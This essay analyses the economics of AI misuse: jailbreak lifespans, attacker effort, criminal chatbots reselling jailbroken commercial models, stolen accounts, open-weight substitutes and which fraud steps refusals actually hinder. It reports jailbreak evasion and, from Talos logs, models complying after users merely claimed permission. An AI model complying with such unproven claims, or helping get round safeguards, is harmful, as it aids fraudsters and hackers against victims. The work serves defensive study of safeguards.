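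Bans and identity checks have created small markets. Hughes and colleagues found a lively trade in resold chatbot accounts on cybercrime forums, along with requests for help evading bans. A misuser can therefore spend money instead of time, but risks being cheated by the seller. In the first half of 2026, the researchers saw a notable increase in scams, usually fake offers of access to Claude. Forum members also talked much more about phone farms, racks of mobile phones that make one operator look like many customers, as a way around the device checks used by technology companies in general. Some members discussed using faked pictures or video to pass identity checks on social networks, so a determined misuser may be able to pass an AI provider's check too.

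Referral to the police is the most serious risk in the table, but perhaps not the one misusers think about most. Felson and Clarke thought that offenders worry less about eventual punishment than about somebody stepping in on the spot, and a ban is much closer to that kind of intervention. Still, some forum members have noticed that a chatbot is a convenient place for the police to watch them, and that belief could deter people even if the police seldom look.

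Providers use the last three strategies in the table much less. Reducing rewards is difficult because the useful answer is the reward, and a provider rarely sees what happens to it afterwards. Watermarks are an exception. Forum members have begun to request and advertise services that remove them from AI images, which suggests that watermarks make an image less valuable to at least some misusers. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that providers could tune their models so that large-scale automation oversupplies its own market and each operator earns less. The idea is attractive, but it is hard to see how a provider could reduce spammers' earnings this way without also reducing those of honest marketers.

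Provocations get hardly any attention, though they may matter for the curious beginners who make up much of the audience for unrestricted chatbots. A refusal is a nuisance to a fraudster, but it may be the reason someone who treats the model as a puzzle keeps trying.

### How an effort budget runs out

Time, money and skill make up a misuser's effort budget, and each can only partly replace the others. Someone with money can buy an account or pay somebody who knows a working jailbreak, while a teenager with a free weekend and no bank card has to search for a jailbreak.

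The total time a misuser spends also depends on how often they have to find a new jailbreak. Suppose finding one takes two hours. A fraudster whose scheme runs for six months spends two hours in all if the first jailbreak keeps working throughout. If each jailbreak lasts only a week, the scheme needs about 26 of them, which takes 52 hours. In general, the total time is *f* × *d* / *l*, where *f* is the time it takes to find a jailbreak, *d* is how long the scheme runs and *l* is how long each jailbreak lasts.

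Frequent repairs to a safeguard are therefore a heavy burden on people who need a model every day, because their workarounds soon stop working. The repairs make no difference to someone who wants one humiliating picture of a classmate this afternoon, but that person might well give up at the thought of a two-hour search for a workaround. A fraudster who makes a few hundred dollars a week could probably put up with spending two hours a week on it.

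The risk a ban poses to a misuser also depends on how hard the account is to replace. For someone who is banned once a month and pays $20 for a new account each time, bans are a minor business expense. The same ban is a much bigger setback if the account holds weeks of unfinished work, or if opening another one requires a second convincing identity.

### Evidence that attackers avoid work

Conventional hackers are the best-studied people in a position comparable to that of AI misusers. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) started from the observation that attackers on the web were using only about 100 of some 50,000 software flaws in public databases. This conflicts with most risk models in computer security, which assume that an attacker who can exploit a flaw eventually will.

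Their explanation is that writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, is expensive, while continuing to use an old one costs almost nothing. An attacker who has a working exploit will postpone writing another while

*C* / (*rN*) > *δ* / (*λ* + *δ*) × (*θ*′ − *θ*).

The left side is the cost of the new exploit, *C*, divided by what the attacker could earn from all *N* target computers at *r* apiece. On the right, *θ* is the share of computers that the old exploit can break into, and *θ*′ is the share that the old and new ones can break into together. The remaining fraction depends on how fast owners repair their computers, *λ*, and how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later, *δ*. If two flaws affect exactly the same version of a program, the second gives access to no new computers, so *θ*′ equals *θ*, the right-hand side is zero, and any cost at all is a reason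 to wait. The all-powerful attacker of conventional security models is the special case in which *C* falls to zero.

The model predicts that people who attack computers in bulk will mostly use one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Allodi and colleagues tested this on records from the security company Symantec, whose products had logged attacks on more than a million computers over up to three years. They compared pairs of attacks on similar computers to see whether the second used the same flaw as the first. It usually did. A new flaw became more likely than the old one only after about 800 days, and about a fifth of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit.

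One pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7 seemed to be an exception to the rule, because attackers used both against the same version. The code for the second turned out to be a rearranged copy of the first, with different variable names, so it had taken almost no effort to write. This fits the theory, though Allodi and colleagues found the explanation only after seeing the exception. The results for server software were less clear, and the model accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how many computers were attacked.

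According to *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018), exploit kits, which criminals sell or rent to one another, used only three or four exploits each but drove millions of attacks, and attackers reused the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them at scale.

Another possible explanation, besides laziness, is that very few people can write a reliable exploit and they have no time to write more. Allodi and colleagues doubt this because many sellers compete in the underground markets, but they cannot rule it out without watching exploit writers at work. They also limit their claim to mass attackers. Specialised groups that go after a few valuable targets will study a victim and tailor an attack to it, and criminals who attack chip-and-PIN cards update their methods quickly.

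In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley approached the same puzzle from the victim's side. About a fifth of internet users had chosen a pet's name or an important date as a password, yet most of them came to no harm in any given year. People often describe security as a chain that breaks at its weakest link. That description suits an attacker who is after one particular person. Someone who attacks a million people at once has to make a profit on the whole million:

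(1 − *s*) × (*p*₁*g*₁ + *p*₂*g*₂ + …) > *C*.

Here *s* is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, *p* is the chance of getting into each person's account, *g* is what the attacker would gain from it, and *C* is the cost of attacking everybody. If 1% of customers use their dog's name as a banking password, and software can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%, the attacker gets into one account in a million. If a hundred attackers try this, they all reach the same account and share the money in it. People with weak passwords escape because the money in so few accounts wouldn't cover the cost of finding them.

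Criminals may also not use an attack because an easier one is available. Researchers found an elegant way to make payment terminals accept a stolen European card without its PIN. Florêncio and Herley point out that criminals had little reason to use it, since European shops also accepted American cards that had no PIN.

Attackers who avoid work can still do more damage as the number of recorded flaws grows. If that number doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 in a year while the share that attackers exploit stayed at 1%, the number of exploited flaws would rise from 500 to 1,000. If attackers wanted only a fixed number of working exploits, the share would halve. Exploits that are easier to develop could keep the share at 1%, because a lower *C* shortens the wait for the next exploit in the model of Allodi and colleagues. More attackers, or more kinds of software worth attacking, could also keep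 it there.

### From software flaws to jailbreaks

Most people who misuse AI models for money are plausibly work-averse attackers. They would use whatever gets an answer until it stops working, then switch to the next easiest option, and would ignore the many other jailbreaks that a laboratory could demonstrate. Jailbreaks differ from software flaws in two ways that limit this comparison, and the two differences have opposite effects.

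Old exploits stay useful because owners repair their computers slowly. Allodi and colleagues cite research in which owners could take more than six months to repair 90% of vulnerable systems. If repairs happen at a constant rate, half the computers are still open to attack after about eight weeks. The provider of a hosted AI model can change its safeguards for every customer on the same day, so a jailbreak can stop working for everyone overnight. This breaks the assumption in Allodi and colleagues' model that an exploit takes almost no effort to maintain. They warn that attackers might behave differently if that changed.

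The other difference favours the misuser. Florêncio and Herley's bulk attacker faces a million separate defenders, most of whom have taken some care, but someone who attacks a chatbot's refusals faces only one. The weakest link does matter here, because what works once will often work for everybody who copies it. Florêncio and Herley's argument applies again later in the crime, when a fraudster has the chatbot's emails and must find enough people who will fall for them.

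Because people can copy jailbreaks, using one may take much less effort than finding one. If an expert spends ten hours finding a jailbreak and a thousand people copy it, the search works out at 36 seconds per copier. A test that records how many hours an expert needed measures the effort of finding a jailbreak, not the effort of using one. The people who copy it benefit only if it reaches them before the provider blocks it.

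### How long jailbreaks last

In the forum study by Hughes and colleagues, a person claiming to have helped build one of the best-known "Dark AI" chatbots admitted in early 2024 that anybody could get the same or better results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak. After late 2024, the study describes widespread frustration on the forums because working methods had become hard to find and usually lasted a week or a few days. Forum members then began sharing jailbreaks for open-weight models, which keep working because developers cannot update a copy on someone else's computer. These models were generally slower and much less useful, and they needed expensive hardware. In the study's update to July 2026, jailbreaking was still a major preoccupation and the methods had become more elaborate.

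The researchers say they did not expect this finding in a paper so critical of the AI industry. They conclude that safeguards add enough friction and cost to hold back large-scale misuse, even when they are fairly easy to get around, but cannot deter a motivated attacker. They suggest tracking what sellers charge for forbidden images over time, since a rising price would mean the images had become harder to make.

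These lifespans come from people's complaints rather than from measurement. The jailbreaks that forum members discuss publicly are also the easiest for a provider to find and block. Someone whose method has worked for six months has good reason to keep it secret, so the true average could be longer than the forum reports indicate. Secrecy is less likely to explain the change after 2024, because it would have affected the earlier reports as well.

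### Why Talos found almost no resistance

In the prompt logs that Talos collected from hackers' computers, however, safeguards added little effort. Biasini reports that misusers usually just told the model that they had permission, and it complied. This takes a few seconds and no skill. When a model did resist, that made little difference. One person dropped a model that refused and gave the task to an uncensored version, which completed it. Another model objected to helping someone who ran denial-of-service attacks, which knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, but by then the person already had the software.

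A sentence was enough to get past safeguards in the Talos logs, yet forum members spent weeks hunting for jailbreaks, possibly because the two groups were using different models. Many forum members said that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had lighter safeguards than its American rivals, so the choice of model matters to some extent. But Talos saw the same weakness in every model and platform in its logs, so one careless company can't be the explanation. The type of product could matter more. The logs came from coding tools, whereas many of the forum complaints were about general chatbots. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the banned accounts in their study had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so the Talos logs cover a common form of misuse.

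The timing of the evidence explains less. Forum members complained from late 2024 until at least mid-2026, and Talos published its analysis in August 2026. Some of the logs may predate the real-time blocking that Anthropic described in June, so a few of the same requests might fail now. But that would not explain why forum members already found jailbreaks scarce in 2025.

The subject of the request probably explains the most. Hackers want much of the same help from a coding tool as security professionals do. Companies pay people to attack their systems, so a user who claims to have permission is often telling the truth. Talos identifies the central difficulty as helping the professional without helping the criminal, when the two may type the same words. There is no comparable excuse for requesting a sexual picture of a real person who has not agreed to it. Forum members were also often looking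 for a jailbreak that would make a chatbot answer anything, rather than help with a single task. Such a jailbreak is harder to get, and the provider is more likely to notice and repair it.

The two studies also looked at different people, and the way each study found them exaggerates its result. People who cannot get a jailbreak to work ask for help on forums, while those who can have less reason to post. The Talos logs came from people who were already working with AI tools, and anyone who gave up after a refusal would have left a very short log or none. So safeguards probably look harder to beat in the forum posts than they are, and easier in the logs.

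Present evidence suggests that the effort needed to get past a safeguard varies widely. Hacking requests that sound legitimate take almost none, while requests that could never be legitimate require misusers to search repeatedly for a way through. A single figure for the effort a jailbreak takes would hide most of this range. Nobody has yet confirmed the range by having the same people make the same requests to the same models.

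The range is also a good argument for identity-verified access. The Talos hackers succeeded because they could claim permission without proving it. A verification programme requires some proof, so a false claim takes preparation and may expose the person who makes it. This would do little against a misuser who can buy a verified professional's account or who already uses an uncensored model. It would also inconvenience honest researchers, which is a real drawback when a provider wants them to find flaws before criminals do. But it would add effort to a step that, judging by the logs, currently takes misusers almost none.

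### Whether a warning is enough

A warning adds almost no effort or risk for the misuser. It takes away an excuse, such as "I didn't know this was illegal" or "everybody looks at this", but the person can still carry on. One of the few large evaluations of warnings concerns people who searched for child sexual abuse material on Pornhub, a legal pornography site.

From early 2021, users in the United Kingdom who entered certain search terms saw a warning that the material was illegal and a referral to Stop It Now, a confidential service for people worried about their sexual interest in children. In March 2022 the site added a simple chatbot that gave prewritten replies and did not use generative AI. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) analysed what users did next. The evaluators included Richard Wortley, the psychologist whose criticism had led Cornish and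 Clarke to add provocations to their list.

Of nearly 2.2 million sessions that triggered a warning between May 2022 and April 2023, almost 82% triggered only one, and the evaluators call these the "desist group". In 5,637 sessions, about 0.25% of the total, people kept searching no matter how many warnings appeared. People whose first action was a forbidden search usually stayed on the site and watched legal videos.

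The 82% is weaker evidence of deterrence than it seems. Some of the search terms were ambiguous, so many people may have seen a warning by accident and would never have made a second such search anyway. The figure also counts sessions rather than people. The site used a cookie to recognise returning visitors, so anyone who used private browsing to hide a forbidden search would have appeared as a new visitor next time. One persistent person could therefore be counted as several people who stopped.

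Comparisons over time are more informative. In July 2021, with the warning alone, 0.101% of UK searches on the site triggered it. A year later, with the chatbot added, the share was 0.080%, about a fifth lower. In July 2023 the partners switched the chatbot off for nearly a month, and the share was 0.088%, about 9% higher than the July before. This pattern would be expected if the chatbot reduced these searches. However, the site had also changed the wording of the warning twice that spring and summer. When the chatbot came back in August, the evaluators found no significant difference from the period with the warning alone, although they had only a few weeks of data.

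All of these comparisons are between a warning with a chatbot and a warning alone. The data include no period before the warnings began, so they cannot show how many searches the warning itself prevented. Searches declined over the two years, and Scanlan and colleagues think the project was at least partly responsible. They acknowledge that other things could have contributed, and they do not know whether people moved to other websites or the dark web.

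Few people accepted the offer of help. The site displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times, which led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the Stop It Now website and at least 68 calls or chats with its helpline. Even 68 contacts may matter a great deal if some of those people would otherwise have abused a child. But if the project reduced searches, it was mainly because people stopped when they saw the message, since very few can have stopped because of counselling.

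The message also may not have worked by removing excuses. A warning that appears seconds after a search shows users that their search was detected, and for many people the fear of being caught would be a far stronger deterrent than guilt at being reminded of the law. An AI provider could test which effect mattered by showing a randomly chosen half of users a notice about the law and the other half a notice that the company reviews such requests, then counting how many in each group tried again.

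## At which steps of a crime does a model help, and what could replace it?

Online fraud involves several kinds of work, and chatbots are much better at some of them than at others. How much harm a refusal prevents therefore depends on which step the fraudster wanted help with and what could replace the chatbot. Fraudsters discuss these steps in separate communities on darknet forums, so researchers can use those communities to roughly identify the steps of the crime.

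In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from Dread, a large English-language forum on the anonymity network Tor. These date from February 2018 to January 2026 and come from nine communities about fraud, which the researchers grouped into six stages. They then searched the posts and comments for 32 AI-related expressions, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake". The second column of the table illustrates the stages with an invented fraudster who poses as a bank and tricks its customers into sending money.

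| Stage | What the fraudster needs | Posts and comments on Dread | Number that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A fake bank website, perhaps some malware | 65,332 | 682 (1.04%) |
| Data acquisition | Customers' names, phone numbers and card details | 102,059 | 96 (0.09%) |
| Technique | A method that works against this bank | 171,290 | 286 (0.17%) |
| Identity | Documents for opening an account in a false name | 16,645 | 30 (0.18%) |
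| Execution | Customers who pay, and a bank that lets the payments through | 6,467 | 3 (0.05%) |
| Extraction | A way to turn the payments into money that is safe to spend | 11,231 | 5 (0.04%) |

Of the 50,761 accounts, 71.6% posted in only one stage, which suggests that many fraudsters do one part of the work and get the rest from other people. *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes* (Fiorinelli and Zucca, 2025) points out that selling such help is often more profitable and less risky than offending directly. A fraudster who is used to buying help can buy it from another person when a chatbot refuses.

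Sundriyal and colleagues go further and argue that the last three stages belong to separate groups of specialists, who overlap less than chance would predict. Their figures don't really support this. Most accounts posted only a couple of times within a day, and an account that posts once can appear in only one stage. Their estimate of the overlap expected by chance also seems to ignore community size. It predicts about 892 shared users for the banking and laundering communities and almost the same number for hacking and laundering, although the hacking community had seven times as many users as the banking one. If posting in the banking and laundering communities were unrelated, about 141 accounts would have posted in both (2,065 × 3,478 / 50,761), but 259 did. Fraudsters probably do specialise, but the people at the end of the chain are more familiar with each other's work than the paper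 suggests.

### The bank fraud, step by step

The fraudster starts with a fake website. A model can write the code and adapt it when the real bank changes its design. Before chatbots, fraudsters bought malware or phishing kits, which are ready-made copies of well-known login pages. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found one malicious program on sale for $399. Someone whose chatbot refuses can still buy a kit, and mainly loses the ability to customise it.

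The fraudster also needs to know who the bank's customers are. A model can pick out promising victims from a stolen list, but the list itself has to come from a thief or a market. Genesis Market dealt in about 1.5 million stolen digital identities before police seized it in 2023. According to Cisco Talos, sellers of criminal chatbots advertise links to tools that check stolen card numbers and send bulk email. Those tools would work just as well without a chatbot, so a refusal at this step is little more than an inconvenience to the fraudster.

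For advice on method, the main alternative to a model is other fraudsters. Dread's general fraud community alone holds more than 168,000 posts and comments. A chatbot answers faster and will keep answering a beginner's basic questions. Forum members are more likely to know which banks have recently tightened their checks, though a newcomer may struggle to tell good advice from bad.

Then somebody has to open an account to receive the money. Generated faces, voices and documents can help, because many banks now ask new customers to prove their identity through a phone camera. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports on a talk by Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official now at the security company Halcyon. One tool she showed supposedly gets past identity checks 92% of the time. That is the seller's figure, but criminals apparently want the tool enough to look for pirated copies.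 An ordinary chatbot's refusal makes little difference to someone who can buy a specialist product like this. Criminals can also still use the older alternatives: a forged passport, a stolen identity, or a money mule, a real person who lets them use their account.

A model probably saves the most work in talking to victims. A hired caller can talk to only one person at a time, in the languages they speak. Kaiser described an AI call centre that covers 25 languages, has learned from more than 150,000 calls and plays background office noise to reassure the victim. Generated video can be even more persuasive. Fiorinelli and Zucca report that a finance worker at a multinational firm sent fraudsters about $25.6 million in early 2024 after a video call in which every colleague was fake.

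How much a model's refusal hinders a fraudster at this step depends on the kind of talking the fraud requires. A fraudster can produce a short email posing as a bank with a template and translation software, or with almost any model. A model that holds thousands of conversations at once is much harder to replace, because templates can't answer questions and human staff have to be paid. The Chinese dating-app studio in Anthropic's September report still paid people to take its video calls.

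Finally, the fraudster has to move the stolen money. A model can explain how laundering works or follow payments through a cryptocurrency's public records. It cannot provide mules willing to receive the money or exchanges willing to handle it, and fraudsters needed both long before chatbots existed. A model's refusal at this step hardly hinders the fraudster.

The steps also limit one another. Suppose the fraudster's messages persuade customers to send $8,000 a week, but the available accounts can take only $5,000 before banks freeze them. The fraudster earns the smaller amount. A chatbot that doubled the $8,000 to $16,000 would add nothing, while a second mule who could take another $5,000 would add $3,000. If the accounts could take $12,000, the same chatbot would add $4,000 a week.

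### Why talk about AI is a poor measure of its use

Only 8 of the 1,102 AI mentions on Dread came from communities devoted to the last two stages. This fits the idea that cashing out depends more on people and accounts than on text, but part of the explanation is that few people post in those communities. If they had mentioned AI as often as Dread's fraud communities did overall, they would have produced about 52 mentions. The hacking community raises that average a lot, and without it the expected number falls to about 24, which is still three times the actual count.

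But people post about things that are new, difficult or for sale, so a fraudster who uses a chatbot to translate messages has little reason to mention it. In Dread's card-theft community, where AI was a rare subject, posts about it drew twice as many comments as other posts, while in the hacking community, where it was common, they drew no more than others. Sundriyal and colleagues interpret this as novelty wearing off. Once that happens, mentions could level off or fall while use keeps growing.

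The search also missed some posts, because the published list of terms does not include "AI" on its own or the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. The study represents the execution stage with a single community about banks and their security. Fraudsters who discuss how to keep a victim talking would probably do so somewhere else, so we can learn very little from the 3 mentions in that stage about the step where a model seems most useful. Posts in the identity and execution stages also tend to be brief offers, and the actual dealing presumably happens in private messages.

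Evidence from outside the forum shows how much use can stay hidden. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) describes seven exposed servers that the security company SOCRadar linked to partners of two ransomware groups. The servers held more than seven times as many messages as there were mentions of AI in eight years of Dread. Ransomware differs from bank fraud, and one conversation can contain hundreds of messages, but a few criminals can clearly use AI heavily without leaving much trace in public discussion. The FBI also received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses above $893 million, though victims often can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote to them.

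Online talk about AI tools can also exaggerate how much they are used. Halcyon monitored 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five underground markets, and counted 38 posts about AI tools in December and 1,486 in February. Use is very unlikely to have grown 39-fold in two months, and a few sellers with automated advertising could have produced much of the increase.

Sundriyal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether operators find AI of little use in the last stages, have not yet adopted it there, or use it without discussing it. The Dread figures are reasonable evidence of where fraudsters seek and discuss AI tools, but weak evidence of where those tools do the most damage.

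### Criminal chatbots and their suppliers

A fraudster whose usual chatbot refuses could subscribe to one advertised as not refusing. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examined how one such service works: Kriminal, which was on sale in the summer of 2026. Kriminal appears in Google's search results and takes payment in cryptocurrency. It has a limited free version, and paid plans run from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800, or five to seven cents a message. It also sells a dossier on a named person for 55 to 90 cents and traces a cryptocurrency payment for 12 cents.

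ThreatDown, a security company, read the code that Kriminal's website sends to visitors' browsers and found that the service is a jailbreak around other companies' models, although Kriminal had told customers it was not. The code lists xAI's Grok as the main engine, and models from Mistral and Meta for special tasks. The chatbot also named Grok when the researchers asked what it ran on. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) points out that the evidence for another supplier, Anthropic, is weaker. The code mentions Claude but does not show how Kriminal gets access to it, and the chatbot did not confirm the connection.

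ThreatDown's warning that such services give criminals frontier AI for the price of a Netflix subscription is too strong for Kriminal. Its code lists versions of Grok 3, and although the chatbot claimed to be Grok 4, even that model was more than a year old by August 2026. Kriminal's own statistics also suggest light use. It advertised more than 18,400 messages and 2,300 active users, or about eight messages each. If those numbers are accurate, most customers tried it briefly and left, much like the curious beginners on the forums.

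Luciferus, which appeared on the Russian-language forum Exploit in August 2026, seems to work differently. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that it runs on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, although the seller claims to have built the model. The forum advertisement offers plans at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the service's own website charges $22, $34.75 and $47.14, and nobody has explained the difference. Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple piece of malware and received source code, but did not run it, so the test shows that Luciferus answers such requests but not whether the answers are any good.

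MessiahGPT, another service advertised that August, is cheaper still. It starts at $8 a month and gives visitors 50 free queries without registration, according to Paubox. These prices wouldn't be much of an obstacle for a fraudster who makes a few hundred dollars a week. A teenager who has never bought cryptocurrency might have more trouble making the payment than affording it.

People were selling such services before these names appeared. Lin and colleagues studied 14 of them from 2023, most of which charged between $65 and $199 a month or sold messages in small bundles. At least two ran on GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. Others used older OpenAI models, and three services stopped working when OpenAI retired two of those models in January 2024. OpenAI did not retire them to fight crime, but the shutdowns show how much a reseller depends on its supplier. Of the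 nine services the researchers obtained, only four still worked in March 2024.

Many buyers of criminal chatbots got nothing. The researchers paid for access to WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never received it, and other WormGPT customers complained of the same thing. The researchers also traced 84 payments, worth $28,325 in just under two months, to the cryptocurrency addresses of WormGPT, the most famous criminal chatbot of its time. That is decent money for the seller, but it suggests dozens of customers rather than thousands, and some of them were presumably cheated. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* quotes a Sophos researcher who says that scammers often target would-be scammers, particularly beginners. Rapid7 likewise describes many of the more recent services as short-lived, deceptive or old products under new names.

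Most of the evidence since then also points to resale. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two services that ran on those companies' models, one of which appeared on a forum in February 2025. At the end of that year, Trend Micro found that the market had come to consist mainly of sellers of jailbroken access to commercial models, with few genuinely independent ones. Exceptions besides Luciferus include Nytheon AI, described in SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*.

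A fraudster who moves from Grok to Kriminal may still be using Grok, so the move may not count as a switch to a substitute. If xAI improves its safeguards or bans the reseller, every Kriminal customer loses service at once, whereas banning an ordinary fraudster stops one person. The reseller will presumably open another account or change supplier, and it has more money and motivation to do so than most of its customers. Grok's terms prohibit jailbreaking and reselling, but according to SiliconANGLE neither company has said publicly whether it acted against the accounts behind Kriminal. A service built on an open-weight model has no model supplier that can cut it off, though it still needs somewhere to run the model and a way to get paid.

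### Stolen and resold accounts

Jailbroken services and stolen accounts made up most of what Halcyon found on sale, and they were the cheapest, starting at 10 cents for a stolen ChatGPT account. Red Sky Alliance, citing the security company Trellix, reports that a member of the Exploit forum was buying Claude session cookies in bulk. A session cookie is a small file that keeps a customer logged in, so whoever has it can often use the account without the password.

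A stolen account can replace one that the provider has banned, but it does little for someone whose request the model won't answer, because it comes with the same model and the same refusals. The exception would be an account with special permissions, such as one belonging to a security professional who has passed a provider's identity check.

A stolen account mainly helps the fraudster hide. The fraudster's requests appear among those of a real customer with a normal history and a valid bank card, so the provider may take longer to notice them, and when it does, it will find the customer instead of the fraudster. The customer may notice strange conversations and change the password, but at 10 cents an account, the fraudster can afford to lose one every day.

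### How far behind open-weight models are

A misuser with an open-weight model doesn't need a provider, so the quality of open-weight models matters more than that of any other substitute. In December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days the best open-weight models trailed the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on a general index of ability, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

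Other measurements of the gap between open and closed models are similar or slightly larger. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average at four months for the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, which it equates to closed models handling tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the best closed model can do a job that would take a person twelve hours, the best open model can do one that would take about seven.

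These figures may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public, but by eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen, and a fraudster's requests are more like the private questions.

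For much of the bank fraud, however, the gap between the substitute and the frontier hardly matters, because models could already write a plausible email years ago. The gap matters only for tasks that the substitute can't yet do, including long, complicated ones such as breaking into a company's network and working out which payments to redirect. Even there, open-weight models are no longer weak. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that one of them, GLM 5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

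The best open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, and they take up 550 gigabytes when stored at four bits each. A misuser can rent machines, but then the hosting company has a customer record and could in principle notice the misuse. Smaller models run at home but give worse results, which fits the complaints that Hughes and colleagues found on cybercrime forums.

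Models without safeguards are easy to find. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified more than 11,000 uncensored models, one of which had over 19 million downloads, and traced some of them to hundreds of malicious applications. ThreatDown, cited by SiliconANGLE, counted 6,644 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose makers openly labelled them "uncensored" or something similar. These models had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Downloads are a very rough measure of misuse, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly and many users only want the models for things like erotic fiction.

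### Comparing the alternatives

Criminals appear to know which substitutes are useful. ReliaQuest reports that forum members put less effort into specialised criminal models than into manipulating mainstream ones or switching to uncensored open-weight ones. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) describes hackers who fear that AI will take away their work. If a model can do a hired hacker's work, a criminal whose model refuses can hire a hacker instead, at whatever wage the hacker will now accept.

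The prices in the table come from the sources above. The entries for skill and risk are mostly inferences from how each alternative works.

| Alternative | Price | Quality | Skill needed | Risk of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | Free, or an ordinary subscription | About as good, if it agrees to help | Very little | The new provider can monitor and ban |
| Open-weight model | Free to download, but the best need expensive or rented hardware | Three to six months behind on most measures; small models are much worse | Little for a small model, considerable for a large one | Very low at home, higher on rented machines |
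| Criminal chatbot | $8 to $99 a month in 2026 | At best that of the underlying model; sometimes nothing arrives | Very little | The seller, and perhaps the model's provider, can read the messages |
| Stolen or resold account | From 10 cents | Same model, same refusals | Little | Low at first, until the owner or provider notices |
| Ready-made scripts and kits | Free when out of date; $399 for one program in 2023 | Tested, but hard to adapt and familiar to security software | Some | The seller knows the buyer, and defenders may recognise the tool |
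| Hired people | Wages or a share of the proceeds | Good at conversation and judgement, but slow to scale | Some ability to manage and to judge character | They can talk to the police, or steal the money |

No alternative is best in every respect. Another company's model is the easiest to try. An open-weight model is the safest for the misuser but the hardest to use. Hiring people is the oldest solution and probably still the best for receiving money. The ranking also depends on who the misuser is. An open-weight model may be an excellent replacement for a programmer, but a small-time fraudster who can't install one uses a kit instead.

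### Where a safeguard matters most

We can measure a model's help at one step as *v*, the time or money it saves compared with using no AI or paid help. Let *s* be the saving from the best alternative, after subtracting its extra price, trouble and risk. If the alternative is worth using, a refusal leaves the misuser worse off by *v* − *s*. This difference is the model's uplift at that step, and the most that a perfect safeguard could take away.

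Suppose a chatbot saves the bank fraudster ten hours a week on emails, and an open-weight model saves nine. If the chatbot refuses, the fraudster loses one hour a week. Now suppose a leading voice model saves a hundred hours a week on phone calls, and the best alternative saves forty. If the voice model refuses, the fraudster loses sixty hours a week, which is enough to ruin many small schemes. These numbers are invented, but losing help with calls probably does set the fraudster back more than losing help with emails. A safeguard matters most where the model's help is large and the substitutes are poor. It matters little for laundering, where the model's help (*v*) is small, and for short emails, where the substitute's help (*s*) is nearly as large as *v*.

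Refusals also harm honest users, and this can reverse the choice of which requests to refuse. Small businesses and banks ask for polite emails about payments every day. A filter strict enough to stop the fraudulent ones would annoy many honest users while adding only an hour a week to a fraudster's work. Calls in which a machine claims to be a named bank's employee are easier to single out, because few people outside the bank have a legitimate reason to request them.

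A company's safeguard also achieves more when its competitors have similar ones. If only one company's voice model refuses to impersonate a bank and a rival's equally good model does it, *s* is almost as large as *v* and the refusal achieves little. If every leading company's model refuses, the fraudster has to use an open-weight model or hire callers, and *s* is smaller.

Refusals delay the fraudster less as open-weight models improve and *s* rises. A refusal that adds sixty hours to the fraudster's work today may add ten next year. Based on the measurements above, safeguards on a new ability work for roughly three to ten months before a freely downloadable model catches up, and somewhat longer against people who can't run a large model. Banks could use those months to stop treating a familiar voice as proof of identity, which would protect customers whichever model the fraudster uses.

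## When crime is blocked in one place, does it move elsewhere?

A good substitute weakens a safeguard only if misusers switch to it. Some won't know it exists, and others will decide it isn't worth the trouble. We don't know how many would switch, but criminologists have been asking the same question about burglars, robbers and car thieves since the 1970s. They usually find that some of the blocked crime moves elsewhere but most does not. The results vary a lot, though, and in at least one case people did something worse instead.

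### What the reviews found

Hesseling's 1994 review, *Displacement*, covers 55 publications whose authors had looked specifically for displacement. Of these, 49 evaluated a preventive measure that seemed to have worked, and six reported interviews with offenders. Twenty-two of the 55 found no displacement, and six of those 22 found a diffusion of benefits. The other 33 found some displacement, most of it limited.

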